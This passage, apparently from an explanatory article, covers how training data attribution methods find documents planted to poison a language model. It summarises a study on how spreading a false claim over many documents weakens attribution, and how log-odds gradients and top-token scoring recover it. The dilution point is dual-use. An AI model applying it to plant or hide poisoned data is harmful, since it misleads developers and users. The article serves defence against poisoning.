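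After finding the examples, the developer still has to retrain the model without them or try to remove the behaviour through further training.

### When many documents teach the same thing

When an attacker plants many documents, each one has less effect on the model's answer. In the earlier calculation with fifty pages for Oslo and five for Bergen, removing one Oslo page lowers the probability of "Oslo" only from 90.9% to 90.7%, but removing all fifty would eliminate the false answer. The actual effect of removing one page could easily be smaller than the random variation between training runs.

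In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of documents stating a fact affects attribution. They used LoRA to teach a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 50 invented facts, each stated in 1 to 50 differently worded documents, and measured what share of a fact's documents each attribution method ranked at the top. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the documents and EK-FAC found 70%. With 50, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC found 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the test questions reduced TRAK's share to almost zero.

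Part of the problem is that only a few words in each document state the fact, and the usual methods average over the whole document. The loss makes this worse. If the trained model gives the right word in a document probability $p$, then

$$\text{gradient of the usual loss} = (1-p) \times \text{gradient of the negative log-odds}$$

where the negative log-odds are $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. At $p = 0.99$, the usual gradient is only 1% of the other one. The better the model has learned the crucial word, the less that word contributes to the document's score.

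Yu and colleagues therefore used the log-odds gradient and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact and misleading extra documents, a simple comparison of gradients found 1% of the right documents. Either change alone raised this to about a third, and both together raised it to 100%. On a separate set of real facts, they removed the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and retrained the model. Its accuracy fell by 46% when the ranking used both changes and by 30% when it used neither.

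This suggests that spreading a claim over many documents doesn't necessarily hide it, at least in fine-tuning. But the experiments used one-word answers, and the best number of tokens to count depended on the task. The full comparison of methods took about 2,400 GPU-hours for a 4-billion-weight model and small datasets. Nobody has shown that the improved methods can find 250 poisoned documents among the billions used in pretraining.

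Keyword search did well in these experiments because the facts contained unusual names. For a false claim about the Tarn Institute, searching the training data for "Tarn Institute" and "Oslo" would be a sensible first step that takes little computation. The search can't distinguish a planted page from one containing an honest mistake, and it would miss a claim that the model inferred from documents that never state it, such as documents that give only the institute's distances from several cities.

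Different methods can also point to different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. Before accusing a website of poisoning a model, a developer should therefore check the result with more than one method and, where possible, by retraining without the suspected pages.
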